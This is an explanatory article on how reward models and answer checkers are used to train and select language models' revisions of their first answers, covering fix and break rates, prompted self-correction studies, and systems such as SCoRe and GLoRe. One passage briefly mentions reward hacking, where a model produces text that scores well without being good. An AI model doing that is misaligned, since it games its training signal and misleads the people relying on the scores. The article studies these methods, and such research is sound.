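# Using Reward Models to Train and Select Language Models' Reflections on Their First Answers

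## What is being rewarded when a model reflects on its first answer?

A large language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. After answering a question, it can review its answer, comment on what may be wrong, and write a new one. Researchers call this self-correction, self-refinement or reflection. They hope that a model often has the knowledge to solve a problem it first got wrong, and that it can use the failed attempt to reach a better answer. But the model may also replace a correct answer with a wrong one.

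A reward is a number that rates a piece of text. Developers can use rewards to train a model to revise well, or only to decide which of its answers to keep. The number may come from a reward model (a second model trained to score text) or from an answer checker (a fixed rule, such as comparison with an answer key). On a first reading of this literature, it is often unclear whether the reward rates the first answer, the comments on it (the reflection) or the new answer (the revision).

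### One problem, two answers

In *Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning*, Kumar, Zhuang and colleagues (2024) give an example from a model they trained at Google DeepMind. The model had to find the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves remainder 2. Its first answer correctly replaces the three factors with 4, 6 and 8, which leave the same remainders, and multiplies them to get 192. It then gives the remainder of 192 as 1, but the correct remainder is 3, because 7 × 27 is 189.

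The model then receives a stock instruction saying that the solution might contain an error and asking it to correct any error and rewrite the solution. The instruction suggests a misunderstanding of the question as the cause, which was not the case here, and does not reveal whether the first answer was right. In its revision, the model replaces 8 with 1 before multiplying, gets 24, and answers 3.

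This exchange has no separate reflection. Many other systems ask for one, and here it might have said, "192 is correct, but 192 − 189 = 3, so the remainder is 3 and not 1." A checker that has the correct answer, 3, gives the first answer a 0 and the revision a 1. It can't score the reflection, because there is no answer key for comments. Rewarding the reflection requires either using the score of the revision that followed it or training a model to judge reflections.

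### Four places for the reward

Surveys usually sort these methods by stage. *Sailing by the Stars* (Wu, 2025) distinguishes rewards used during training, during generation and after generation. *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (Yang, Xerri and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes selecting training data, updating the model and refining its outputs. A slightly finer division is useful for reflection, because two training methods can use the same score but reward different text.

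The least invasive option is to choose between versions, which leaves the model unchanged. The model writes both solutions to the remainder problem, a reward model scores each, and the system returns the one with the higher score. GLoRe, a system with separate models for refinement, uses a reward this way.

Developers can also use a reward to filter training examples. They sample many complete runs (question, first answer, reflection, revision), keep the ones that score well, and fine-tune the model to imitate them. Wu's survey lists this as rejection-sampling fine-tuning. The run above would pass a filter that requires a wrong answer followed by a right one. The score usually isn't used after filtering, so the model learns to imitate everything in the run, including any bad habits.

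The other two places are in reinforcement learning, where the model produces text, receives a reward for it, and becomes more or less likely to produce such text again. The model being trained is called the policy, a rule that assigns probabilities to possible outputs. If the reward trains the revision, as in Kumar and colleagues' method, SCoRe, the tokens of the second solution become more probable when that solution is right. If the reward trains the reflection, the tokens of the comment become more probable when the revision after it is right. A weakness of the second arrangement is that "I should check my arithmetic" gets the same reward as "192 − 189 = 3" if a correct revision follows.

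### Where the score comes from

The usual way to build a reward model starts from preferences. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the standard recipe. Take a prompt and two responses to it, and have a person (or another model) say which is better. Take a language model and replace its last layer, the one that predicts the next token, with a small layer that outputs a single number r. Score both responses. Write r_w for the score of the winner and r_l for that of the loser. The recipe assumes that the probability of a judge preferring the winner depends only on the gap between the scores:

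P(winner preferred) = σ(r_w − r_l), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Training then adjusts the reward model to make the recorded preferences as probable as possible, which comes to the same thing as minimising the loss

−log σ(r_w − r_l).

When the two scores are equal, σ is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. The loss falls to 0.13 if the winner's score is higher by 2, and rises to 2.13 if it is lower by 2. Training therefore corrects the reward model most strongly on pairs it ranks in the wrong order. The two solutions to the remainder problem would make a natural training pair, with the revision as winner.

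Adding 100 to every score would leave the loss unchanged, so a score of 1.3 has no meaning by itself and does not mean "probably correct". It has meaning only when compared with another score for the same prompt. This makes the scores useful for comparing a first answer with its revision, but less useful for setting a threshold below which the model should try again.

The accuracy of a preference-trained reward model depends on the judges as well as the training. For *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT models, labellers ranked between four and nine responses to each of about 33,000 prompts. The resulting reward models predicted the preferences of the labellers who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, and those of other labellers 69.6% of the time. The labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of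 the time. These figures are old and concern everyday requests, so they are weak evidence about maths scoring today, but they do show that a preference-trained reward model imitates the judgements of people who often disagree with one another.

The outcome reward model (ORM) is a variant for problems with right and wrong answers, and it doesn't need pairs. Each training example is one solution, labeled 1 if the final answer is correct and 0 if not. The ORM learns to predict that label, in the common version at every token of the solution. Its output is an estimated probability of being right, so a threshold does make sense here. Lambert points out that errors of reasoning do not enter the training signal. A solution that reaches the correct answer, 3, through faulty reasoning is still labeled 1.

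An answer checker involves no learning. In Lambert's maths example, the checker extracts the boxed final answer and compares it with 77. In the programming example, it runs a Fibonacci function against known values and gives a reward of 1 only if every test passes. Within its domain, a checker takes little compute and is hard to exploit, but like an ORM it doesn't assess the reasoning. Its main limitation is that someone must already have the answer key or the tests. An ORM can learn from a checker's verdicts and then score new problems that have no key, though it is sometimes wrong. Wu adds that learned reward models need expensive data and are prone to overfitting and reward hacking (text that scores well without being good), while rules can be too narrow to work for more than one task.

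Much of the evidence on training models to revise comes from experiments that used checkers, not reward models. Kumar and colleagues, for instance, used binary rewards throughout, based on whether the answer matched the reference in maths and whether the code passed all tests. The distinction can be easy to miss because Wu's survey defines "reward model" broadly enough to include fixed rules. A result obtained with a checker shows that a model can learn to revise when the reward is nearly always right, but not whether the same training works with a scorer that gets a quarter of comparisons wrong.

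### From a score to a changed model

Policy-gradient methods turn a score into an update of the policy. Leaving out refinements, the change to the model's parameters θ is proportional to

A × ∇ log π(text | context).

Here π is the probability that the policy assigns to the text it just wrote, and the gradient ∇ log π is the direction in parameter space that makes this text more probable. The advantage A sets the sign and size of the step. It is the reward minus a baseline, usually some average reward, so the step makes text more likely if it scores above the baseline and less likely if it scores below. SCoRe uses REINFORCE, the simplest algorithm of this family.

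Pushing on a learned reward model for long enough tends to turn up text that scores well and reads badly. A KL penalty restrains this. Developers keep a frozen copy of the model from before training, the reference model, and subtract from the reward a charge for moving away from it:

r − β log( π(text) / π_ref(text) ).

Averaged over the policy's own samples, the log term is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution has moved from another, and β sets how heavily that divergence is penalized. The danger is smaller with checkers, and Lambert reports that many recipes for training reasoning models now turn the penalty off. In training for revision, a heavy penalty on the first answer alone can also be used to keep the first answers largely unchanged while the revisions change.

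Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, is a popular way of getting the baseline. Older methods train an extra model to predict the expected reward, and *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) notes that this extra model is typically as large as the policy. GRPO instead samples a group of outputs for the same prompt and compares them with each other:

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group) / (standard deviation of the group).

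Suppose the policy writes eight revisions and the checker passes two. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so the two right revisions each get an advantage of about +1.73 and the six wrong ones each get about −0.58. If all eight are right or all are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

Standard GRPO with a single outcome reward gives every token of an output the same advantage. What it rewards also depends on what counts as the prompt. If each of the eight samples is a complete run with its own first answer, a run can beat the average just because its first answer was right, and a reflection that contributed nothing gets the same advantage as the rest of the run. If all eight samples are revisions of the same first answer, luck in that answer no longer affects the comparison.

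### Fix rate, break rate and break-even

Whatever the training, the final score depends on three numbers. Let p be the accuracy of the first answers. The fix rate f is the share of wrong first answers that revision makes right, and the break rate b is the share of right first answers that it makes wrong. Right answers at the end are either right ones that survived or wrong ones that revision repaired:

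final accuracy = p(1 − b) + (1 − p)f.

Subtracting p gives the change, (1 − p)f − pb, so revision helps only if (1 − p)f is larger than pb. This follows from the definitions and holds for any model and task, and several groups have derived it in different notation. *Confidence v.s. Critique* (2024) treats 1 − b as a model's confidence in its right answers and f as its capacity for critique.

Take a model with p = 0.9 and f = 0.3. Out of 1,000 problems it gets 100 wrong at first and repairs 30 of them. It has 900 right answers to lose, so it breaks even at 30 losses, a break rate of 3.3%. Anything above that and the second look does harm. The tolerance shrinks quickly as first answers improve:

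| First-answer accuracy | Wrong first answers per 1,000 | Break-even break rate if f = 0.3 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 500 | 30% |
| 75% | 250 | 10% |
| 90% | 100 | 3.3% |
| 95% | 50 | 1.6% |

Reitich (2026) calculates in *Correction and Corruption* that when 95% of a model's first answers are correct, reflection lowers accuracy if it makes more than one in nineteen of those correct answers wrong, even if it fixes every wrong answer.

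Measurements on real models bear this out. *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026) studied 29 models with openly available weights. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems, Llama-3.1-8B had a fix rate of 35.0% and a break rate of 19.1%, and revision raised its accuracy by 25.5 percentage points. On BoolQ, a set of yes/no reading questions, the larger Llama-3.1-70B had the same fix rate and a much lower break rate of 5.4%, but revision lowered its accuracy by 1.1 points. The small model's initial accuracy was 17.4%, so it had few correct answers to break. The large model started at 89%, and at that accuracy and fix rate, revision lowers accuracy when the break rate exceeds about 4.2%.

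That 17.4% is somewhat suspicious because Llama-3.1-8B ordinarily does far better on grade-school problems. Part of the gain may come from first answers that the checker could not read and that the revision merely restated in the expected form. *The Calibration Floor* (2026) warns of this problem and separates changes of format from changes of content, which a fix rate otherwise counts together.

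The value of f may also fall as models improve. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) reports that 62% of GPT-3.5's errors were calculation slips, compared with 22% of a stronger DeepSeek model's. It proposes that strong models' remaining errors are mistakes in setting up the problem, which rereading seldom fixes. This hypothesis is based on a handful of models. If it holds, reflection helps more accurate models less, because they have fewer errors to fix and each is harder to fix.

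Papers calculate fix and break rates with different denominators, which causes confusion. *S²R* (2025) divides as above, using the number of wrong first answers for the fix rate and the number of right ones for the break rate. *Refining Over Resampling* (2026) divides both its recovery and regression rates by the total number of questions, so they equal (1 − p)f and pb, and subtracting the second from the first gives the change in accuracy. Kumar and colleagues also divide by all problems in their tables. They list 15.8% of problems as going from right to wrong for their untrained model, Gemini 1.5 Flash. Since 52.6% were right at first, the break rate was 30%. Their prose mixes the two conventions. The trained model's 14.5% is a fix rate, but the 1.4% given for right answers that it changed is a share of all problems, equivalent to a break rate of about 2.3%.

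### Knowing that the first answer was wrong

The break rate also separates two experimental settings that can look alike. In intrinsic self-correction, the model revises without outside information about whether its first answer was right. With oracle feedback, a source with access to the correct answer tells the model whether it was right, and typically the system revises only the wrong answers. In that case b is zero by construction, so revision cannot lower accuracy, and final accuracy is p + (1 − p)f.

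Reitich shows the difference with figures that Huang and colleagues published for GPT-4 on 200 GSM8K problems. The model's first answers were right in 191 cases. After intrinsic self-correction 183 were right, and after revision guided by the answer key, 195. Revision with the answer key couldn't turn a right answer wrong, so the model must have fixed exactly four answers. In intrinsic self-correction, it could have fixed between zero and nine of the nine wrong answers, and it broke eight more than it fixed, so between eight and seventeen.

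A gain under oracle feedback therefore doesn't show whether a model can leave its right answers alone, which is most of the task for an accurate model. Failure under oracle feedback is more informative. *More Yap Less Meaning* (2026) gives small models the true answer, not just a verdict of right or wrong, on the reasoning that a model that can't correct its solution even then won't be able to do so unaided.

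A study can use an answer key during training without being in the oracle setting. SCoRe's checker scores both answers during training but is absent at test time, when the model must judge for itself whether anything needs changing. A learned reward model that picks between the two answers at test time is an intermediate case, because its judgement comes from outside the policy but can be wrong. The relevant break rate is then the share of correct first answers that the whole system discards, measured after the reward model's choice.

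## Why is asking a model to check its answer not enough?

The simplest way to get a revision is to prompt the model to review its answer and then prompt it to answer again, with no reward or training. Methods that train reflection with a reward have to beat this baseline. Much of the baseline's apparent strength in early reports came from how researchers set up the experiments.

### Self-Refine and Reflexion

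In *Self-Refine* (Madaan, Tandon and colleagues, 2023), a single model writes an answer, writes feedback on it, and then rewrites the answer using the feedback. Feedback and rewriting continue for up to four rounds, and each rewriting prompt includes all the earlier drafts and comments. Worked examples in the prompts show the model how to write useful feedback, which points to a specific place and proposes a change. In one case, the model wrote a program that added the numbers from 1 to n in a loop. In its feedback, it called the loop slow and suggested the formula n(n+1)/2, which it used in the next draft.

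When models revised their first answers, scores rose by about 20 points on average across seven tasks. Judges preferred GPT-4's refined dialogue replies to its first drafts 74.6% of the time. In grade-school maths, however, GPT-4 gained only 0.2 points and GPT-3.5 gained nothing. ChatGPT got about a quarter of the maths problems wrong, yet its feedback was "everything looks good" in 94% of cases. The gain in maths grew to more than 5 points when the model had an outside source to identify wrong answers.

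*Reflexion* (Shinn, Berman and colleagues, 2023) builds such a source into the procedure. A model attempts a task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. After a failure, the model writes a short note on what went wrong. It keeps up to three of these notes and starts the task again with them in its prompt, while its weights stay the same.

The evaluator differs from task to task. For programming, it can be a set of unit tests that the model writes itself. For HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles, it is the answer key, and the model retries only the questions it got wrong. With the relevant passages supplied, accuracy on 100 HotpotQA questions rose by 14 points. Accuracy was 8 points higher with the notes than when the model saw only its last failed attempt, but in both cases the model had been told that its answer was wrong.

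### The answer key and the first prompt

In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) repeated such experiments with and without the answer key. The table gives percent accuracy after up to two rounds of revision. CommonSenseQA is a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge.

| Model and test | First answer | Revised with the key | Revised without the key |
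|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K | 75.9 | 84.3 | 74.7 |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 75.8 | 89.7 | 41.8 |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 82.0 | 85.5 | 80.0 |
| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 49.0 | 59.0 | 43.0 |

Even the gains with the answer key don't require much reflection. CommonSenseQA questions have five options, so a model that is told its choice is wrong and guesses at random among the remaining options, for up to two rounds, will fix half of its errors on average. Guessing this way would raise GPT-3.5's accuracy from 75.8% to 87.9%, close to the 89.7% it reached with the key.

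Without the key, GPT-3.5 lost almost half its accuracy on the same test. Huang and colleagues suggest that the wrong options often look relevant to the question, so asking the model to find problems pushes it towards one of them. How much accuracy fell depended heavily on the prompt's wording. One round of revision lowered Llama-2's accuracy on GSM8K from 62.0% to 43.5% with one feedback prompt and to 58.0% with another. None of the three prompts Huang and colleagues tried raised accuracy for either Llama-2 or GPT-4-Turbo. Zhang later compared five revision instructions on BoolQ across 11 models, and all five lowered average accuracy. The neutral one lowered it least, and instructions that pressed the model to switch changed more answers from right to wrong than from wrong to right.

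Huang and colleagues also object to the first prompt in one of the Self-Refine tasks, which is to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts. That prompt did not make clear that all the concepts had to appear, but the feedback prompt asked the model to look for missing ones. With Self-Refine, ChatGPT's coverage of the concepts rose from 44% to 67%. When Huang and colleagues put the requirement in the first prompt, the model covered 81.8% at the first attempt, and applying Self-Refine to that answer lowered coverage to 75.1%. They did not retest the dialogue and style tasks, and they accept that models may be better at judging tone or safety than at judging their own reasoning.

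A first attempt can also be weak because it is too short. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, gave multiple-choice questions to small open-weight models and challenged every answer by asking whether the model was sure. With up to 1,024 tokens for its reply, Qwen3-4B fixed 43.2% of its wrong answers and gained 5.7 points. With 96 tokens it gained nothing. Lee concludes that tests with short replies hide self-correction, which seems right. But the first answer was a single letter with no reasoning before it, so the challenge gave the model its first chance to reason. Without a comparison run in which the model reasons at length from the start, we can't tell whether the gain came from reconsidering the answer or could have been had by reasoning the first time.

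### Hard questions, easy questions and newer models

Later results are mixed. In Zhang's study, revision lowered accuracy in 39 of 82 combinations of model and task: 20 of 28 on BoolQ, 10 of 28 on GSM8K, and 9 of 26 on a test of causal inference.

Difficulty accounts for some of the variation. In the doctoral dissertation *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Yang (2026) had a model sample several answers to each HotpotQA question, criticise each one, and then write a final answer using all the answers and criticisms. To get enough cases at every level of accuracy, Yang mixed in wrong answers that the model had given to slightly altered questions. On questions that people had labelled easy, reflection stopped helping once about 20% of the candidate answers were right. The threshold was about 30% for medium questions and 50% for hard ones. Part of the pattern is unavoidable, because a model whose candidates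 are all right has nothing to gain, but that doesn't explain why the threshold changes with difficulty. The experiments used a version of GPT-3.5 from June 2023, so they are weak evidence about current models.

*MatSciBench* (2025), a materials science test, shows a similar trend across question difficulty with somewhat newer models. Across five models without extended reasoning, self-correction worsened 342 answers and improved 233. It lowered scores by 2.6% on easy questions and 1.1% on hard ones, so it did less harm on hard questions but still did not help.

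*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) provides the best case for prompting alone. It tested five models or model families, including Claude Haiku 4.5, DeepSeek V3.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, without outside feedback. The largest gains were on SAT, the problem of finding true/false values that satisfy a logical formula. Haiku's accuracy rose from 75.6% to 93.6% and DeepSeek's from 78.6% to 92.7%. Revision turned right answers wrong on at most 2.1% of the problems. A second look should work best on problems like SAT, where a solution is hard to find but easy to check. Across the subtasks of a broad reasoning benchmark, gains also tended to be larger where answers were easier to verify (rank correlation 0.65).

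Their other gains are harder to interpret. On multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, Haiku's score rose from 11.0% to 13.5%. It lost 8.5 of its original 11 points, a break rate of 77%, and gained 11 points on questions it had first got wrong. A model that abandons three quarters of its right answers isn't correcting errors in the ordinary sense, and Haiku's score rose only because it had so few right answers to lose. Stav and colleagues did not compare revision with simply answering again, so we can't tell how much a fresh attempt would have gained.

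### The comparison with people

Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Reflection or Re-Generation?* and gave the same tasks to human annotators. Five models and a pool of crowdworkers each answered once, then saw an earlier answer and could change it. The tasks were to guess the star ratings, from 1 to 10, of 908 film reviews, to match 709 maths answers to the reasoning behind them, and to answer 250 questions about the order of events.

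People improved on all three tasks. Their average squared error on film ratings fell from 2.43 to 2.00, and their accuracy rose from 83.0% to 88.0% on the maths task and from 38.2% to 40.0% on the order of events. All five models got worse at rating films, with errors growing by 5% to 29%, and their results on the other two tasks barely changed.

Two features of the design weaken the contrast between people and models. People started with larger errors on the film ratings than any of the models, so they had more room to improve, and revision brought them roughly level with the models' revised ratings. The prompt also invited disagreement by presenting the earlier answer as the work of "another annotator", asking the model to agree or disagree, and adding that agreement was not required. When Tao and colleagues reran the film task with a prompt that asked for a change only where the model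 found a specific error, the models revised much less and the loss from revision shrank but did not disappear.

Two later models were also tested on the maths task with the original prompt. GPT-5-mini fell from 96.8% to 96.4% and GPT-5.2 from 84.2% to 83.1%. Along with Gemini 3 Pro Preview and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, they are among the most recent models in any of these tests, but their makers have since released newer ones. Models trained to reason at length also recheck their work before giving a first answer, so a separate prompt to check it may help them less.

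### Missed errors, anchoring or a fresh start

Researchers have proposed three main reasons why revision fails: the model can't tell which answers are wrong, it is too influenced by what it wrote before, or it generates another answer instead of repairing the old one.

Models miss many of their own errors and sometimes find errors in right answers. Of the right answers that became wrong in *MatSciBench*, 69.6% did so because the model found a problem that wasn't there. *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026) measures detection and correction separately on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions. Gemma 3 27B flagged 30.8% of its errors and Qwen 2.5 7B flagged 49.6%. When Qwen changed a wrong answer, the new one was right only 27.4% of the time. Both models still gained about 4 points overall, because they rarely changed right answers. Better detection would therefore help,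 but at Qwen's correction rate, most of the errors it caught would be replaced with other wrong answers.

Tao and colleagues found that their models changed wrong answers on the maths task between 3 and 21 times as often as right ones, and took this as a sign that the models could detect their mistakes. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because a model that answered every question afresh, without looking at its first answer, would show the same pattern. The questions it gets right tend to be ones it answers the same way every time.

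Their test of correction is cleaner. They told each model only whether its answer was right. The maths task has four options, so a model that drops its first choice and guesses will be right a third of the time. DeepSeek-R1 recovered 41.3% of its errors and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 37.2%. GPT-4o was at chance, and Mistral Large and Llama 3.1 405B recovered only about 17%. The last two did worse than guessing even after being told that they were wrong, so failing to detect errors can't be their whole problem.

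Falling below chance in this way suggests anchoring, since a model can do so by repeating an answer it could identify as wrong. *Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) tests anchoring by planting a wrong answer in the conversation. Nemotron, an open-weight model from Nvidia, had complete evidence for each question, but its accuracy was 16.1 points lower when the conversation also contained a wrong answer written as the model's own confident earlier reply. OpenAI's gpt-oss lost only 2.0 points, so susceptibility varies a great deal between models.

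However, anchoring does not explain every persistent error. *Not One Belief* (2026) follows 81 TriviaQA questions that Qwen2.5-7B got wrong both at first and when asked again. Repeated asking had corrected three of the answers by the tenth turn. Asking in a new chat, without the first answer, corrected none. This selection favours persistent mistakes, but for these questions the earlier text was evidently not what prevented the model from answering correctly.

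To test the third explanation, Tao and colleagues ran each model ten times with its first answer in view and ten times without it. On film ratings, seeing the first answer made all five models less accurate. On the maths task, it made no significant difference for four models and lowered Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy. On the event-ordering task, it raised Claude's accuracy from 53.0% to 54.8% but helped no other model. Tao and colleagues overlook this gain in their text, but their table of tests lists it as significant. Overall, the models gained almost no accuracy from seeing their first answers, though they may still have used them, since repairs and new mistakes could have cancelled out.

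*Illusions of reflection* (Weatherhead, Salim and Belbasis, 2025) tested whether a model avoids the specific fault it has just described. Eight models had to write new trick questions of the bat-and-ball type, where the obvious answer is wrong, without copying published ones. Three of the eight also acted as judges. Each model then explained why its failed questions had failed, wrote itself advice, and replaced them. The share of valid questions rose from 23% to 44%.

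The judges identified the failures, so this was not intrinsic self-correction, and the valid items stayed unchanged, so the score could not fall. A second attempt at each failed item, with the same 23% chance of success, would have raised the share of valid items to about 41%. Of the replacements that failed, 85% had the same kind of fault as the original, compared with the 75% that Weatherhead and colleagues would expect by chance, given how common each fault was. Counting the valid replacements too, about 61% repeated the original fault. In one case, o4-mini explained that it must not copy a known item, then chose a well-known riddle about lily pads that was on the forbidden list, and chose it again after reflecting.

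Asking models to replace the failed items, with no reflection, worked about as well as two of the three kinds of advice. Written explanations of the failure worked better on average, but for six of the eight models the advantage was too small to distinguish from chance.

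## How can a reward model choose between a first answer and its revision?

A system that stores the first answer can keep it if the revision is worse. Letting a reward model choose between the two could stop wrong revisions from replacing right answers, which is the main weakness of prompted self-correction. But this only works if the reward model is good enough at telling which answer is better.

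### How often the choice has to be right

Kumar and colleagues' figures for Gemini 1.5 Flash before training make a good example. On MATH, a set of competition problems, 52.6% of its first answers and 41.4% of its revisions were right. The problems divide as follows:

| First answer | Revision | Share of problems |
|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 36.8% |
| Right | Wrong | 15.8% |
| Wrong | Right | 4.6% |
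| Wrong | Wrong | 42.8% |

The choice matters only when exactly one answer is right, which is 20.4% of problems. If the selector picks the right answer in a share s of these split cases,

final accuracy = 36.8% + s × 20.4%.

The first answer alone is right in 15.8% of cases, and the revision alone is right in 4.6%. A selector has to choose correctly in about 77.5% of these split cases (15.8 out of 20.4) to match the 52.6% overall accuracy of always keeping the first answer. A perfect selector would reach 57.2%, a gain of 4.6 points. A selector with the 72.4% accuracy of InstructGPT's reward model would reach only 51.6%, and choosing at random would give 47.0%.

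A selector can do better by taking into account which answer is usually right. In these split cases, the first answer is right 3.4 times as often as the revision. Suppose the reward model was trained on preference pairs and is well calibrated, so that when both answers are equally likely to be better before scoring, σ of the score difference matches how often the higher-scored answer is better. The system should then switch to the revision only if the revision scores higher by more than ln 3.4, or about 1.2. With this margin, the selector should on average do no worse than keeping every first answer.

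How much higher the first answer must score to be chosen over the revision depends on the policy. After SCoRe training, the revision alone was correct on 5.8% of problems and the first answer alone on 1.4%, so the system should keep the revision unless the first answer scores clearly higher. Even a perfect selector would add only 1.4 points to the 64.4% accuracy of the trained model's revisions.

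### Deciding before and after the revision

Shridhar, Sinha and colleagues (2023), in *The ART of LLM Refinement*, trained separate models for two decisions. The "Asker" reads the first answer, poses sub-questions about the problem and decides whether the answer needs revising. If so, the large model revises it, and the "Truster" chooses between the two versions. The Truster is a 13-billion-parameter LLaMA model trained with the usual pairwise preference loss on pairs in which the preferred answer is a correct solution.

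On GSM8K, LLaMA 70B's first answers were 59.7% accurate. Revising only the answers that a 13B Asker flagged raised accuracy to 62.7%, and using the Truster to choose between each first answer and its revision raised it to 63.9%. With the same two steps, ChatGPT's accuracy rose from 77.7% to 82.2% and then to 82.6%. Most of the gain therefore came from deciding which answers to revise, which left the Truster with fewer bad revisions to reject. On StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions that require combining several facts, adding the Truster raised accuracy by at most 0.1 points. Shridhar and colleagues suggest that ranking two factual claims is hard for a model that lacks the relevant knowledge.

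They also varied the share of GSM8K answers the system revised. Revising about 30–35% worked best, and revising all of them was worse than revising none.

### GLoRe: when, where and how to revise

In *GLoRe*, Havrilla, Raparthy and colleagues (2024) divide revision into three problems: deciding when an answer needs it, finding the first error, and fixing that error. They used Llama 2-chat models with 7 and 13 billion parameters, and relied on the answers to the training problems rather than on human feedback or a stronger model. They first fine-tuned each model on its own correct solutions until its accuracy levelled off, then used the resulting "student" to generate training data for the rest of the system. The 13B student solved 53% of GSM8K's test problems.

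An ORM trained on the student's solutions handles the question of when. On complete GSM8K solutions, the 13B ORM classified 85% correctly.

The obvious way to find the error, taking the first step where the ORM's score falls below 0.5, tends to place it too early. The ORM's score for an unfinished solution estimates how likely the student is to finish it correctly, which in reinforcement learning is the value function of the student's policy. If the student usually fails at division, even a perfectly accurate ORM will give a division problem a low score before the first step, and the system will flag an error where there is none. This is what Havrilla and colleagues mean by calling the ORM too pessimistic.

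They therefore trained a stepwise ORM on different labels. From each step of a solution, the student writes eight continuations. If any of them reaches the right final answer, the step is labeled good, and otherwise bad. If every step so far is sound but the student finishes correctly only 20% of the time, the ordinary ORM should output 0.2, which is below the threshold. But the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.8⁸, or 83%, so the step will usually be labeled good. The method still often mislabels sound steps on very hard problems. If the student succeeds 5% of the time, a sound step gets a good label only 34% of the time.

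A continuation can also reach the right answer by luck, or by ignoring a mistake in the earlier steps. To limit this, Havrilla and colleagues accept a continuation only if it uses the intermediate results it is meant to verify. They also mark every step before a good one as good, and balance the numbers of good and bad labels at each position so that the model can't score well just by calling early steps good and late ones bad. They checked 257 steps by hand and agreed with 94% of the labels.

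The stepwise ORM raised step accuracy on GSM8K from 73% to 81% for the 13B model and from 74% to 79% for the 7B. On SVAMP, a set of shorter word problems, the 13B model gained only 2 points. The test labels came from the same eight-continuation procedure as the training labels, which favours the stepwise model somewhat. The stepwise ORM was worse at judging complete GSM8K solutions, with 80% accuracy against the ordinary ORM's 85%. GLoRe uses the stepwise ORM to find errors and the ordinary one to choose between answers.

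Two further models rewrite the draft. The global refiner gets the question and the draft and writes a new solution. It learned from pairs of wrong and right solutions to the same question. The local refiner also gets a marker in front of the first bad step. It learned from the successful continuations collected during labelling, so its training examples show how to continue from the last good step. The local refiner may continue along a valid route that the student can't finish, while the global refiner may lose useful work by starting again.

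Without a selector, the global refiner changed overall accuracy by at most about a point, and on GSM8K it made the 7B model slightly worse. When Havrilla and colleagues let the refiners revise only the wrong drafts, accuracy on GSM8K rose by about 10 points on average, because the refiners had learned to fix errors but not to detect them.

The global refiner fixed 28.1% of the 13B student's wrong GSM8K drafts, and the local refiner fixed 28.3%. At least one of them fixed 41.2%, so both fixed only about 15%. When the ordinary ORM located the errors instead of the stepwise ORM, the combined figure fell to 38.4%. Havrilla and colleagues also tried sending the 7B model back to the step the ORM scored highest, whether or not the next step was wrong. This fixed 14% of wrong drafts, compared with 21% when the stepwise ORM marked the first error.

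In the full system, the ORM chooses among the draft and the two revisions, which raises the 13B model's accuracy from 53% to 65%. A perfect selector would keep every correct draft and find a correct revision for 41.2% of the 47% that are wrong, reaching about 72%. The ORM therefore achieved roughly 12 of the 19 percentage points of possible improvement.

The baseline was best-of-three, in which the ORM picks from three independent answers by the student. GLoRe beat it on GSM8K by about 8 points according to the paper's text, or up to 9 according to a figure caption. With a perfect selector, the lead was 11 points in the text and up to 13 in the caption. On SVAMP, best-of-three was much more competitive. This comparison matches the number of answers but doesn't account for training the extra models. Sampling many more answers also works well. With 96 independent answers from the same 13B student,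 the ORM's choice was right 71% of the time.

In a smaller experiment, Havrilla and colleagues trained one ORM with right/wrong labels and another with the pairwise loss, then had each choose among a 7B student's answers. The ORM trained with right/wrong labels picked a right answer 56% of the time, compared with 47% for the other. A second small experiment found that ORMs are more accurate on solutions from the model that supplied their training data. On each of two students' solutions, the ORM trained on that student was 5 to 6 points more accurate than the one trained on the other. Revisions may differ from first answers much as one student's solutions differ from another's, so a scorer trained only on first answers may judge revisions less accurately.

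### Choosing within a chain of revisions

Snell, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective than Scaling Model Parameters*, ran into this problem when they combined reward models with much longer sequences of revisions. They fine-tuned a version of Google's PaLM 2 to revise answers to MATH problems. Each training example showed the model up to four wrong answers, followed by a right one to imitate. At test time, the model could produce a chain of 64 attempts, using the four most recent as context for each new one.

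The training examples never included revisions of right answers, and the model turned about 38% of its right answers into wrong ones at the next step. Average accuracy still rose along the chain because the model corrected more answers than it spoiled. But taking the last answer discards any right answer that the model later replaced with a wrong one, so the system uses an outcome reward model (ORM) to choose from the whole chain.

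The system often runs several chains for the same question, and the ORM then chooses an answer in two rounds. In the first round, it scores every solution in each chain, adds up the scores of solutions with the same final answer, and selects the answer with the largest total. The highest-scoring solution with that answer goes to the second round, where the system repeats the procedure on the solutions selected from each chain. An answer that appears several times can therefore beat one that received a single high score.

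Snell and colleagues had a process reward model (PRM), which scores the individual steps of a solution, trained on the original model's answers. A new outcome reward model (ORM) trained on the revision model's answers worked better on those answers. Including the earlier attempts from the chain in the ORM's input helped slightly. Even without them, choosing from a chain of revisions slightly outperformed choosing from the same number of independent answers, so the extra context doesn't fully explain the advantage of revisions.

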